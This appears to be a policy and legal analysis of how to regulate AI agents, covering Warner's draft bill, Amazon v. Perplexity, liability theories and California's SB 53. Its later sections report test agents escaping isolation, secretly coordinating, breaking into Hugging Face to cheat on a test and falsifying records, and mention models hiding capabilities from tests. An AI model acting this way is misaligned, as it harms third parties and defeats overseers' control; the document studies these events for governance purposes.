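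The June text, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives users a right to choose a "custodial user agent" to act for them on a large platform. It defines this as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Those conditions closely match the chain of proof. The definition does not use the term artificial intelligence, which the draft defines elsewhere, or test for planning, learning or autonomy. A script that reorders printer paper every month could qualify if its owner authorised it properly. An inspector can check an authorisation much more easily than whether software "independently" breaks down a goal, the test SB 1106 would have required.

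The definition shares one of the faults of Osmond and Jego's, because it makes good behaviour a condition. An agent that hid what it was doing would not be "transparent", so its provider could argue that the duties did not apply. This matters less than it would in a law that only imposed duties, because a provider that wants access to the platform has to meet the definition.

A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft covers social media, online retail, personal finance and AI services, among others. The company behind a large platform must:

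- maintain an interface through which agents can act on the same terms as their users;
- offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with any fees or usage limits in proportion to cost, complexity and risk;
- give competing agents an interface equivalent to the one its own agent uses;
- publish documentation, give notice of changes and avoid changes that undermine access;
- file its privacy and security standards with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), report each agent it refuses under them, and give the provider a reason and time to fix the problem.

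The platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent.

The agent has duties to its user:

- protect the user's data and never use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm or departing from the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
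- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another firm's system only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, in which case the recipient has the same duties.

No contract or consent form can waive these duties. The provider must register with the FTC before its agent uses the interface, and take reasonable measures to make the agent comply. "Provider" includes a person who runs an agent only for herself, so a hobbyist with a homemade shopping program would have to register too.

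The FTC would evaluate registrations, remove providers that break the rules, hear appeals when platforms refuse agents, and write the procedures for verifying and revoking authority. It could recognise independent certifiers, and an agent they approved would be presumed to comply. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. NIST would have 180 days to identify open standards for "verifiable delegation", or to write them if none existed. Under the draft, these standards would cover limited and revocable credentials, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records.

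The rules in Senator Warner's discussion draft on AI agents depend mostly on authorisation and the platform's size, and hardly at all on the term "agent". DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) nevertheless describes the proposal as distinctive because it organises a regulatory framework around agents and the platforms they use.

### Gaps in the bill

The draft puts duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. It attributes violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice". Under that wording, a provider that took reasonable precautions might be liable for repeated disloyal purchases but not for a single one. Another provision lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, and it doesn't mention a pattern. The draft would be clearer if it imposed the duties directly on the provider.

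Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, raises a more basic objection to the record-keeping duty. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she argues that nobody can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. She thinks Congress could advance the technology by supporting standards and independent auditing.

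The objection is only partly right, because the draft requires records of the agent's actions, not its reasons. A program outside the model can record that the agent ordered €1,800 of valves at 10:14 without insight into the model. But this log cannot prove loyalty. If the agent chose a more expensive valve from a seller that pays its provider a commission, the log would show the purchase but not whether the commission influenced it. The log would also be of limited use to the shop in the earlier dispute, because the agent has to show it only to the user, who may already have told the agent to delete it.

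Goodman's doubts about the FTC are harder to answer with better drafting. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An agency under political pressure would decide which providers could register, and a provider that lost its registration would lose its guaranteed access to every large platform.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not settle when an agent's actions bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Disputes like the one over the $1,100 trip to Miami would therefore still depend on contract and payment law.

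### Agents that use the ordinary website

A developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by having the agent control the user's own browser and click through the same pages she would, instead of using the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address this design and assumes that agents will come in by a separate "door".

Under the draft, registration is a condition for using the interface, so an agent in the user's browser would not need to register. The other duties would apply only if the agent counted as a custodial user agent. A provider could avoid them by hiding its agent's activity and leaving its authorisation undocumented. The platform could refuse the agent, but would first have to detect it.

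Developers would have some reasons to use the interface anyway. An agent that uses it should break less often than one that clicks on pages designed for people, and a platform that refused a registered agent on security grounds would have to justify the refusal to the FTC. But registered agents could not use customers' data for advertising, so a provider that relies on advertising revenue might well prefer the browser. Heavy users of the interface might also have to pay fees.

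Congress could close this gap by attaching the duties to the act of operating another person's account on a large platform, by whatever route. That alone would be too broad, since password managers and screen readers also work inside people's accounts. Limiting the duties to software that places orders, publishes posts or changes settings would exclude most such tools.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, already has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon.

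Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a label in each request that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October, accused Perplexity of intruding "covertly" and refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November.

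Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Because this trigger is action-based, the parties did not need to agree on what an AI agent is. Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that a platform could shut out another company even if users had willingly shared their passwords with it, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. In March 2026 a district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued.

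On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned in three steps:

1. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
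2. The assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. The user directs the tool, and her browser contacts Amazon. She therefore accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had made much the same argument to the court. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, ordinary people might commit a crime by using an AI browser. The court reached the same result under California's computer-access law.

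The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

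Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The accusation is serious because the ruling relied on how those servers behave. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords.

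### An action-based rule that depended on architecture

The CFAA does not define an agent, but the Ninth Circuit's decision still depended on how Perplexity had built its product. Suppose another company runs the browser on its own servers, and a customer uses it to order the same kettle from Amazon. The company's machine now contacts Amazon, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court might find that the company had accessed the store. Where the browser runs could therefore change who is legally responsible, even when the customer requests the same purchase.

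A court need not treat the machine's location as decisive. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, compares the issue with *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder that a company ran remotely for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A court that applied this reasoning to agents would ask who chose the action, wherever the software ran. That test is more durable than one based on location, but it gets harder to apply as users give vaguer instructions, since someone who tells an agent to "keep the kitchen stocked" has not chosen the particular kettle it buys.

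Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the responsible party once that help passes some still-unknown threshold. He warns that this would lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

The underlying dispute is about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a refusal. It reasonably wants to know who is using its store, particularly if an agent stores passwords. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and a shop may want to block it simply because it helps customers compare prices elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit thought the injunction against Perplexity would limit consumers' choice. Warner's bill is fairer than either company's position because it requires the agent to identify itself and requires the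 platform to let it in unless the platform has a good reason not to.

### Who answers for the action

The Ninth Circuit's decision about who accessed Amazon does not settle who is liable when an agent does something its user never asked for. Legal scholars and lawmakers have proposed several answers.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) begins with the law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and employees. A legal agent acts with a principal's authority and owes the principal loyalty and care. Kolt uses this law to identify familiar problems: the agent knows things its principal does not, has discretion and may delegate to others. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. Goodman cites Kolt's conclusion that a duty of loyalty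 would need special mechanisms in both the design of agents and the rules that govern them.

Agency law is most useful for deciding whether an action was within someone's authority, because courts have centuries of experience with that question. It is less useful as a source of duties for software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Warner's draft borrows the duties of a human agent almost item by item, and so places them on software, which cannot be sued.

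Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), start from the problem that many laws depend on what someone intended, and software has no intentions. They would therefore hold the people and companies behind a system to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

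An attack in July 2026 shows why intention matters. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that agents OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the attack when he introduced his bill, although no user had authorised those agents to act on a platform. The CFAA punishes intentional access, so if the agents were tools and nobody at OpenAI meant them to enter, it would be hard to identify a person who committed the offence. Under an objective standard, a court would instead ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to isolate its tests.

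Deven Desai and Mark Riedl put more weight on software design. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the way programs connect to one another already makes it possible to constrain agents. A program normally sends requests to a bank or an airline through an interface that accepts only certain kinds. Developers can also design agents so that users can better prevent or correct mistakes. In their view, humans remain responsible, and AI agents should not become legal persons.

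This is good advice for preventing harm, and it is consistent with the case for enforcing limits outside the model. But it depends on the agent using an interface designed for programs. Comet's assistant uses pages designed for people, where it can try anything the customer can do. Design also cannot replace a rule about compensation, because even careful developers make mistakes.

A 2026 proposal in Delaware, the state where most large US companies have their legal home, would instead create a new kind of legal entity. An entity legally responsible for an agent's actions could hold money and insurance, and a victim could sue it without first working out which of several firms was at fault. However, a company could place its riskiest agent in an entity with almost no money. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce that danger, but lawmakers would then have to estimate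 in advance how much harm an agent could do.

California took the opposite approach in September 2026 with SB 1159, which excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in several statutes. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion by interpreting "whoever".

These approaches differ in how much they need a definition of an agent:

| Approach | Who answers | Does it need a definition of an agent? |
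|---|---|---|
| Agency law, for authority | The principal, within the authority given | No |
| Agency law, for loyalty and care | In practice, the provider | Yes, to determine which software brings the duties |
| Objective standards | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | No |
| Control through software design | The people who build and use the agent | No, since the same limits work for any program |
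| New legal entity | The entity, up to its assets and insurance | Yes, to determine which systems can have one |
| SB 1159 | The person using the agent | Barely, since the user's rights and duties stay the same |

Objective standards look like the best general rule, with agency law used to decide what a principal authorised. Neither depends on the agent's architecture, and courts can apply both now. Their main drawback is uncertainty, because a company may learn what reasonable care required only after someone has sued it. Specific duties, such as keeping a log or accepting a revocation at once, would reduce that uncertainty.

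### The AI AGENT Act and the four builds

The bill would not cover the utility's firewall, because a firewall is not an online platform. It could cover the payment and the text messages only if the utility's bank and phone carrier were large enough to qualify. The draft's heading refers to an "individual's right", but the text gives the right to "each end user". Suppose the utility counts as a user and buys its pump parts through an account with a retailer that has more than 50 million US customers.

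| Route to the retailer | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface | Covered | Probably covered | Covered for each firm that receives the utility's authority | Covered |
| Utility's own browser | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

How the agent reaches the retailer matters more than how it is built. Build B probably qualifies because the definition does not require planning. Warner's press release supports that reading, since it describes an agent as acting "autonomously or according to preestablished rules". But the draft never defines the word "agent", so a court could still decide that a fixed program is not one in the ordinary sense.

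The bill handles build C better than most rules do. The firm that matches orders can pass the utility's authority to the firm that buys the parts only if the utility has specifically agreed, and the buying firm then takes on the same duties. The bill doesn't cover a firm that only extracts data from documents, which is reasonable because that firm never receives authority to act on the platform. The utility would still have to collect logs from several companies to reconstruct one purchase.

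In build D, the clerk's click does not change the agent's status. It could be evidence that the purchase followed the utility's directions, even if she did not read the request. But no consent can waive the agent's duties. If the agent recommended an overpriced valve because its provider earned a commission, the provider could not use her click as a defense.

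## Harms that action-based rules miss

A duty to telephone a new supplier before paying works because the payment is on the law's list, passes through a bank and can wait a few minutes. But an agent can also do damage through steps that are each permitted, through conversation, or over a channel that nobody controls. Some damage is also too fast or too serious to leave to a last-minute check.

### Harmful sequences

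Suppose the water utility's agent, while briefing a contractor on a repair, reads a confidential file on the network's weak points and then emails the contractor a summary that includes them. The utility allows the agent to read the file and to send outside emails, and only the combination does harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses a similar example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email.

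A threshold on either surface cannot catch the leak, because totals ignore the order of events:

| Order of actions | Files read | Outside emails | Can the email reveal the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then email | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Email, then read | 1 | 1 | No |

Any limit low enough to stop the leak would also stop the harmless email. Kaptein and colleagues propose that a separate program evaluate a function before each step:

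π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would violate a particular policy. For leaks, the program divides the sensitivity level of the most confidential data the agent has touched so far by the highest level on the scale. An outside email scores 0.8 if the agent has read a file at level 4 out of 5, and 0 if it has read only public price lists at level 0. The organisation sets the score at which the program blocks an action or asks a person.

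Ordinary access control depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can forbid all outside emails but not just those sent after the agent has opened a confidential file. A shared record of agents' actions matters when several agents divide the work. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' secrets from its traders. If an advisory agent that knows about a pending deal delegates a task to a trading agent, each may stay within its permissions while together they breach the barrier between advisers and traders.

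A defender of action-based rules can reply that this rule is also action-based, but its condition is about earlier actions instead of a threshold. The leak policy in the paper doesn't use the agent's identity, so it would apply equally to a clerk who opened the file and wrote the email herself. A law could require any organisation that holds such files to check outgoing messages from accounts that have opened them.

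That works when one gatekeeper controls both surfaces, as the utility controls its files and its email. It is much harder when a sequence of actions runs through a bank and a phone carrier, because neither sees the other's part of it. The utility could piece together the whole sequence, but to treat people and software alike, it would have to monitor its staff as closely as its agents.

The method is also untested. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing a product based on it. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, because the data needed to turn them into real probabilities do not exist yet. Combining policies causes further trouble. The paper calculates the chance that an action violates at least one of *n* policies as

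v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, they combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the program might block an action even though no single policy gives it a high score. An agent that can write code might read the file and send the email in one script, which the program would treat as a single step.

### Limiting the length of a sequence

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a cap on the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and argues that nobody can list the warning signs of such an event or observe the whole state of the world, but that an agent's actions are observable.

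Under Osogami's proposal, a developer or deployer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, a maximum number of consecutive autonomous actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator can allow sequences of T actions. Where agents work together, the limit applies to an "action graph" that links all their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

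The evidence would be hard to gather. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them into 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, so a developer could test only a tiny sample. Length is also a poor guide to some dangers, since the leak at the utility took only two actions. Osogami acknowledges that length does not measure risk directly, but claims that the range of dangerous sequences grows with their length. This is more plausible for catastrophes than for leaks.

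The proposal avoids the usual arguments about what an agent is, because Osogami adopts a definition that covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it. But the law would still have to define part of what autonomy means, because the cap counts only autonomous actions and something must interrupt the count. If a click is enough to interrupt it, a utility with a limit of 100 could have a clerk click after every 99 actions and run its agent all year. Osogami expects "careful supervision" from the person, which a regulator would have to define. Counting every action, supervised or not, would remove this problem, but then an ordinary payroll program would reach the limit every month.

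This is still a narrower question than how much agency a system has, because an inspector has to judge only the interruptions. The cap seems most useful as a backstop for agents with access to dangerous equipment, where unnecessary stops do less harm than late ones.

### Persuasion in private

Rules on mass messaging count messages or recipients, but a chatbot can harm one person through a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot gradually convinces a lonely user that her doctor is wrong, and after six months she stops taking her medicine. The chatbot has made no payment and changed no infrastructure, and perhaps none of its messages would have looked alarming on its own.

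Osogami cites three incidents in which people acted on false AI output. A woman lost €830,000 after AI-generated photos and news articles convinced her that she was dating an actor. A legal team filed a court document that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. A professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT wrongly told him that it had written their papers. A rule on payments might have helped the woman if her money passed through a bank that could delay it, but no sensible list of surfaces to regulate would include a professor's marks.

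General law covers many of these harms, whether a person or an AI did the persuading. A victim can sue for fraud or negligence, and the EU's AI Act bans some harmful manipulation. However, these laws mostly take effect after the harm, and the victim has to prove how a private conversation changed her mind. The provider could block this kind of persuasion only by scanning everyone's conversations for slow changes of opinion, which would seriously invade privacy and probably not be very accurate.

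Rules that define the systems they cover work better for these harms. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The definition depends on how the chatbot interacts with people, not on whether it plans or calls tools, so rebuilding the chatbot would not by itself exempt it. The law does exempt bots used only for customer service, although lonely customers might confide in those too.

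### Channels without a gatekeeper

A rule on payments still works when someone runs an agent on their own computer, because the bank still receives the instruction to pay. The model's developer can no longer see what the agent does, which weakens any duty on the developer. An action-based rule fails when the action moves to a channel that no gatekeeper, such as a bank, controls.

Some cryptocurrency transfers go through without anyone confirming them with the owner. The owner of a self-hosted wallet keeps its secret key on her own device. Her software signs a transfer and sends it to a network of computers, which check that the signature is valid and that she has the funds. Nobody on the network is responsible for calling her about a new recipient, so an agent that holds the key can make the same transfer without her.

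Regulators have trouble finding someone to regulate. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. Two years later, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not block the service's unchangeable programs, because they were not property that anyone owned or controlled.

The best answer is to regulate the places where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Most suppliers want euros or dollars, so they eventually use an exchange, which can identify its customers and hold suspicious funds. An exchange could also delay a customer's first large withdrawal to a self-hosted wallet, while an intermediary can still stop the money. These rules would cover most businesses but do little for someone who already keeps her savings in her own wallet. If an agent sends those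 savings to a fraudster, a check when the fraudster cashes out may help her recover the money but cannot prevent the transfer.

Hacking presents a similar problem, because anyone can run a downloadable model without its developer's supervision. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people consider such models three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Banning them would also take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used its own open-source models to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents.

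### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI (2026), it tested its models' hacking ability internally and left off the safeguards it uses for released products, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI says one of the models was a research prototype it never meant to release.

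In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack, which they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. These figures are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and warns that those analyses were often unreliable.

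The intrusion would have been very hard to count under Osogami's proposal. If each of the 700 agents had been allowed 100 actions, together they could have taken 70,000 without any agent passing its limit. A combined limit would have helped only if OpenAI had known that the agents were working together. OpenAI had designed the test on the assumption that they could not.

At Hugging Face, an action-based rule would have had to rely on the victim to stop the attack. The company's security staff and its own AI agents did detect and stop it, but only after the intruders had taken private information. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Other victims may not notice an intrusion at all. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that, within days, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations during similar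 tests, and that two of the three had not detected it.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers that the conduct reported in the Hugging Face incident would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had done it. However, the act requires intentional access, which remains an obstacle to applying it to an AI agent.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round this, using a provision that punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside could count as reckless. KQED reported Hugging Face's comment that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, which would help to show that the danger was foreseeable. But the provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.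 Cohen and colleagues also cite the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose program spread across a computer network without further direction from him. Morris released the program onto the network on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

An executive order of June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter deliberate attackers, but it does not settle who committed the offence when no person chose the target. In Britain, where the main computer-crime law dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence. Such an offence would have to cover testing as well, because OpenAI had not released the prototype.

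A conviction, even if it were certain, would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The best opportunities to prevent the attack were inside OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI has since said that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

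A supporter of action-based rules could propose that they apply earlier, at the test itself. Anyone who tested software's hacking ability with its safeguards off would have to isolate the test, monitor it and stop it if anything got out. This duty makes sense for OpenAI, but thousands of security firms test simple attack programs every day, and the full precautions would be excessive for most of them. The law therefore needs a way to identify the developers whose tests are dangerous.

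### Triggers based on the model or the developer

Legislators have based rules on the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities and the size of the company that develops it. None of these rules requires a definition of an AI agent. They apply before anyone builds a planning loop around the model, and they still apply if the loop later changes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the provision reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Covering internal use is an important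 advantage over a rule that begins when a product goes on sale. Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the prototype that carried out most of the July attack, because OpenAI used it only internally.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, three of the law's four categories of incident clearly did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage,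 from a single incident.

OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so that exclusion may not have applied. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. It is much less clear whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 covered the right company, but its reporting threshold was so high that the company did not have to report anything.

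Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says the veto was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, though a shutdown switch is useful only if staff decide to use it. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

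The law also depends heavily on what companies promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and lets officials check their claims, partly so that the state can collect evidence before it writes stricter rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But a company can reduce its legal risk under such a law by promising less. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. In September, the group said that OpenAI had also failed to publish promised assessments of risks such as loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group would have had less to complain about if OpenAI had promised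 nothing on these points.

Training compute is at least easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of pieces of text in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion values and 15 trillion pieces of text, comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁵. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's, although the model is equally dangerous in both places.

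Osogami's main objection is that training compute doesn't account for what a model works out while it is running. The July attack supports this objection, since OpenAI says its models used a substantial amount of compute during the test to find a way out. Better training methods can also produce the same ability with less compute. Osogami thinks measuring the compute an agent uses while it works would fail too, because many copies can work in parallel, one copy can reuse another's results, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

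A capability trigger targets the danger more directly. For example, a law could require strict isolation for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. The regulator would need an agreed test and threshold, and a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. Running the test can also be the most dangerous step. OpenAI was running this kind of test when its models escaped, so a duty to isolate them that began only after the result would have come too late. Developers would have to take precautions whenever earlier models and partial results suggest that a model might reach the threshold.

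In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer as a business. They would identify the largest developers by a feature such as annual spending on AI research and development, then regulate how those companies manage risk across everything they do. This approach covers unreleased prototypes and tests, and regulators don't have to decide whether each new model has crossed a technical threshold. It also spares small firms, which could not afford a compliance department. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.

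Spending would be a better measure of size than revenue, which SB 53 uses, because a new lab can spend billions of investors' money before it sells anything. But any size test will miss a small company that develops a dangerous model cheaply, and a criminal who downloads one. It can also impose duties on a large company's harmless projects, unless the duties vary with each project's risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to a government testing programme. The programme would look for signs of loss of control, among other dangers. An outside evaluator would have less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result, but the bill would still have to ensure that the government's test environment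 was more secure than OpenAI's.

A narrower change to SB 53 would leave its scope alone and add a trigger based on an event. If a model escaped the environment meant to contain it, a large developer would have to stop the test and tell the state within a few days. This duty would apply regardless of how many people the model had hurt or whether anyone called it an agent, but it would depend on the developer noticing the escape and not explaining it away. OpenAI's staff noticed the first escape about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
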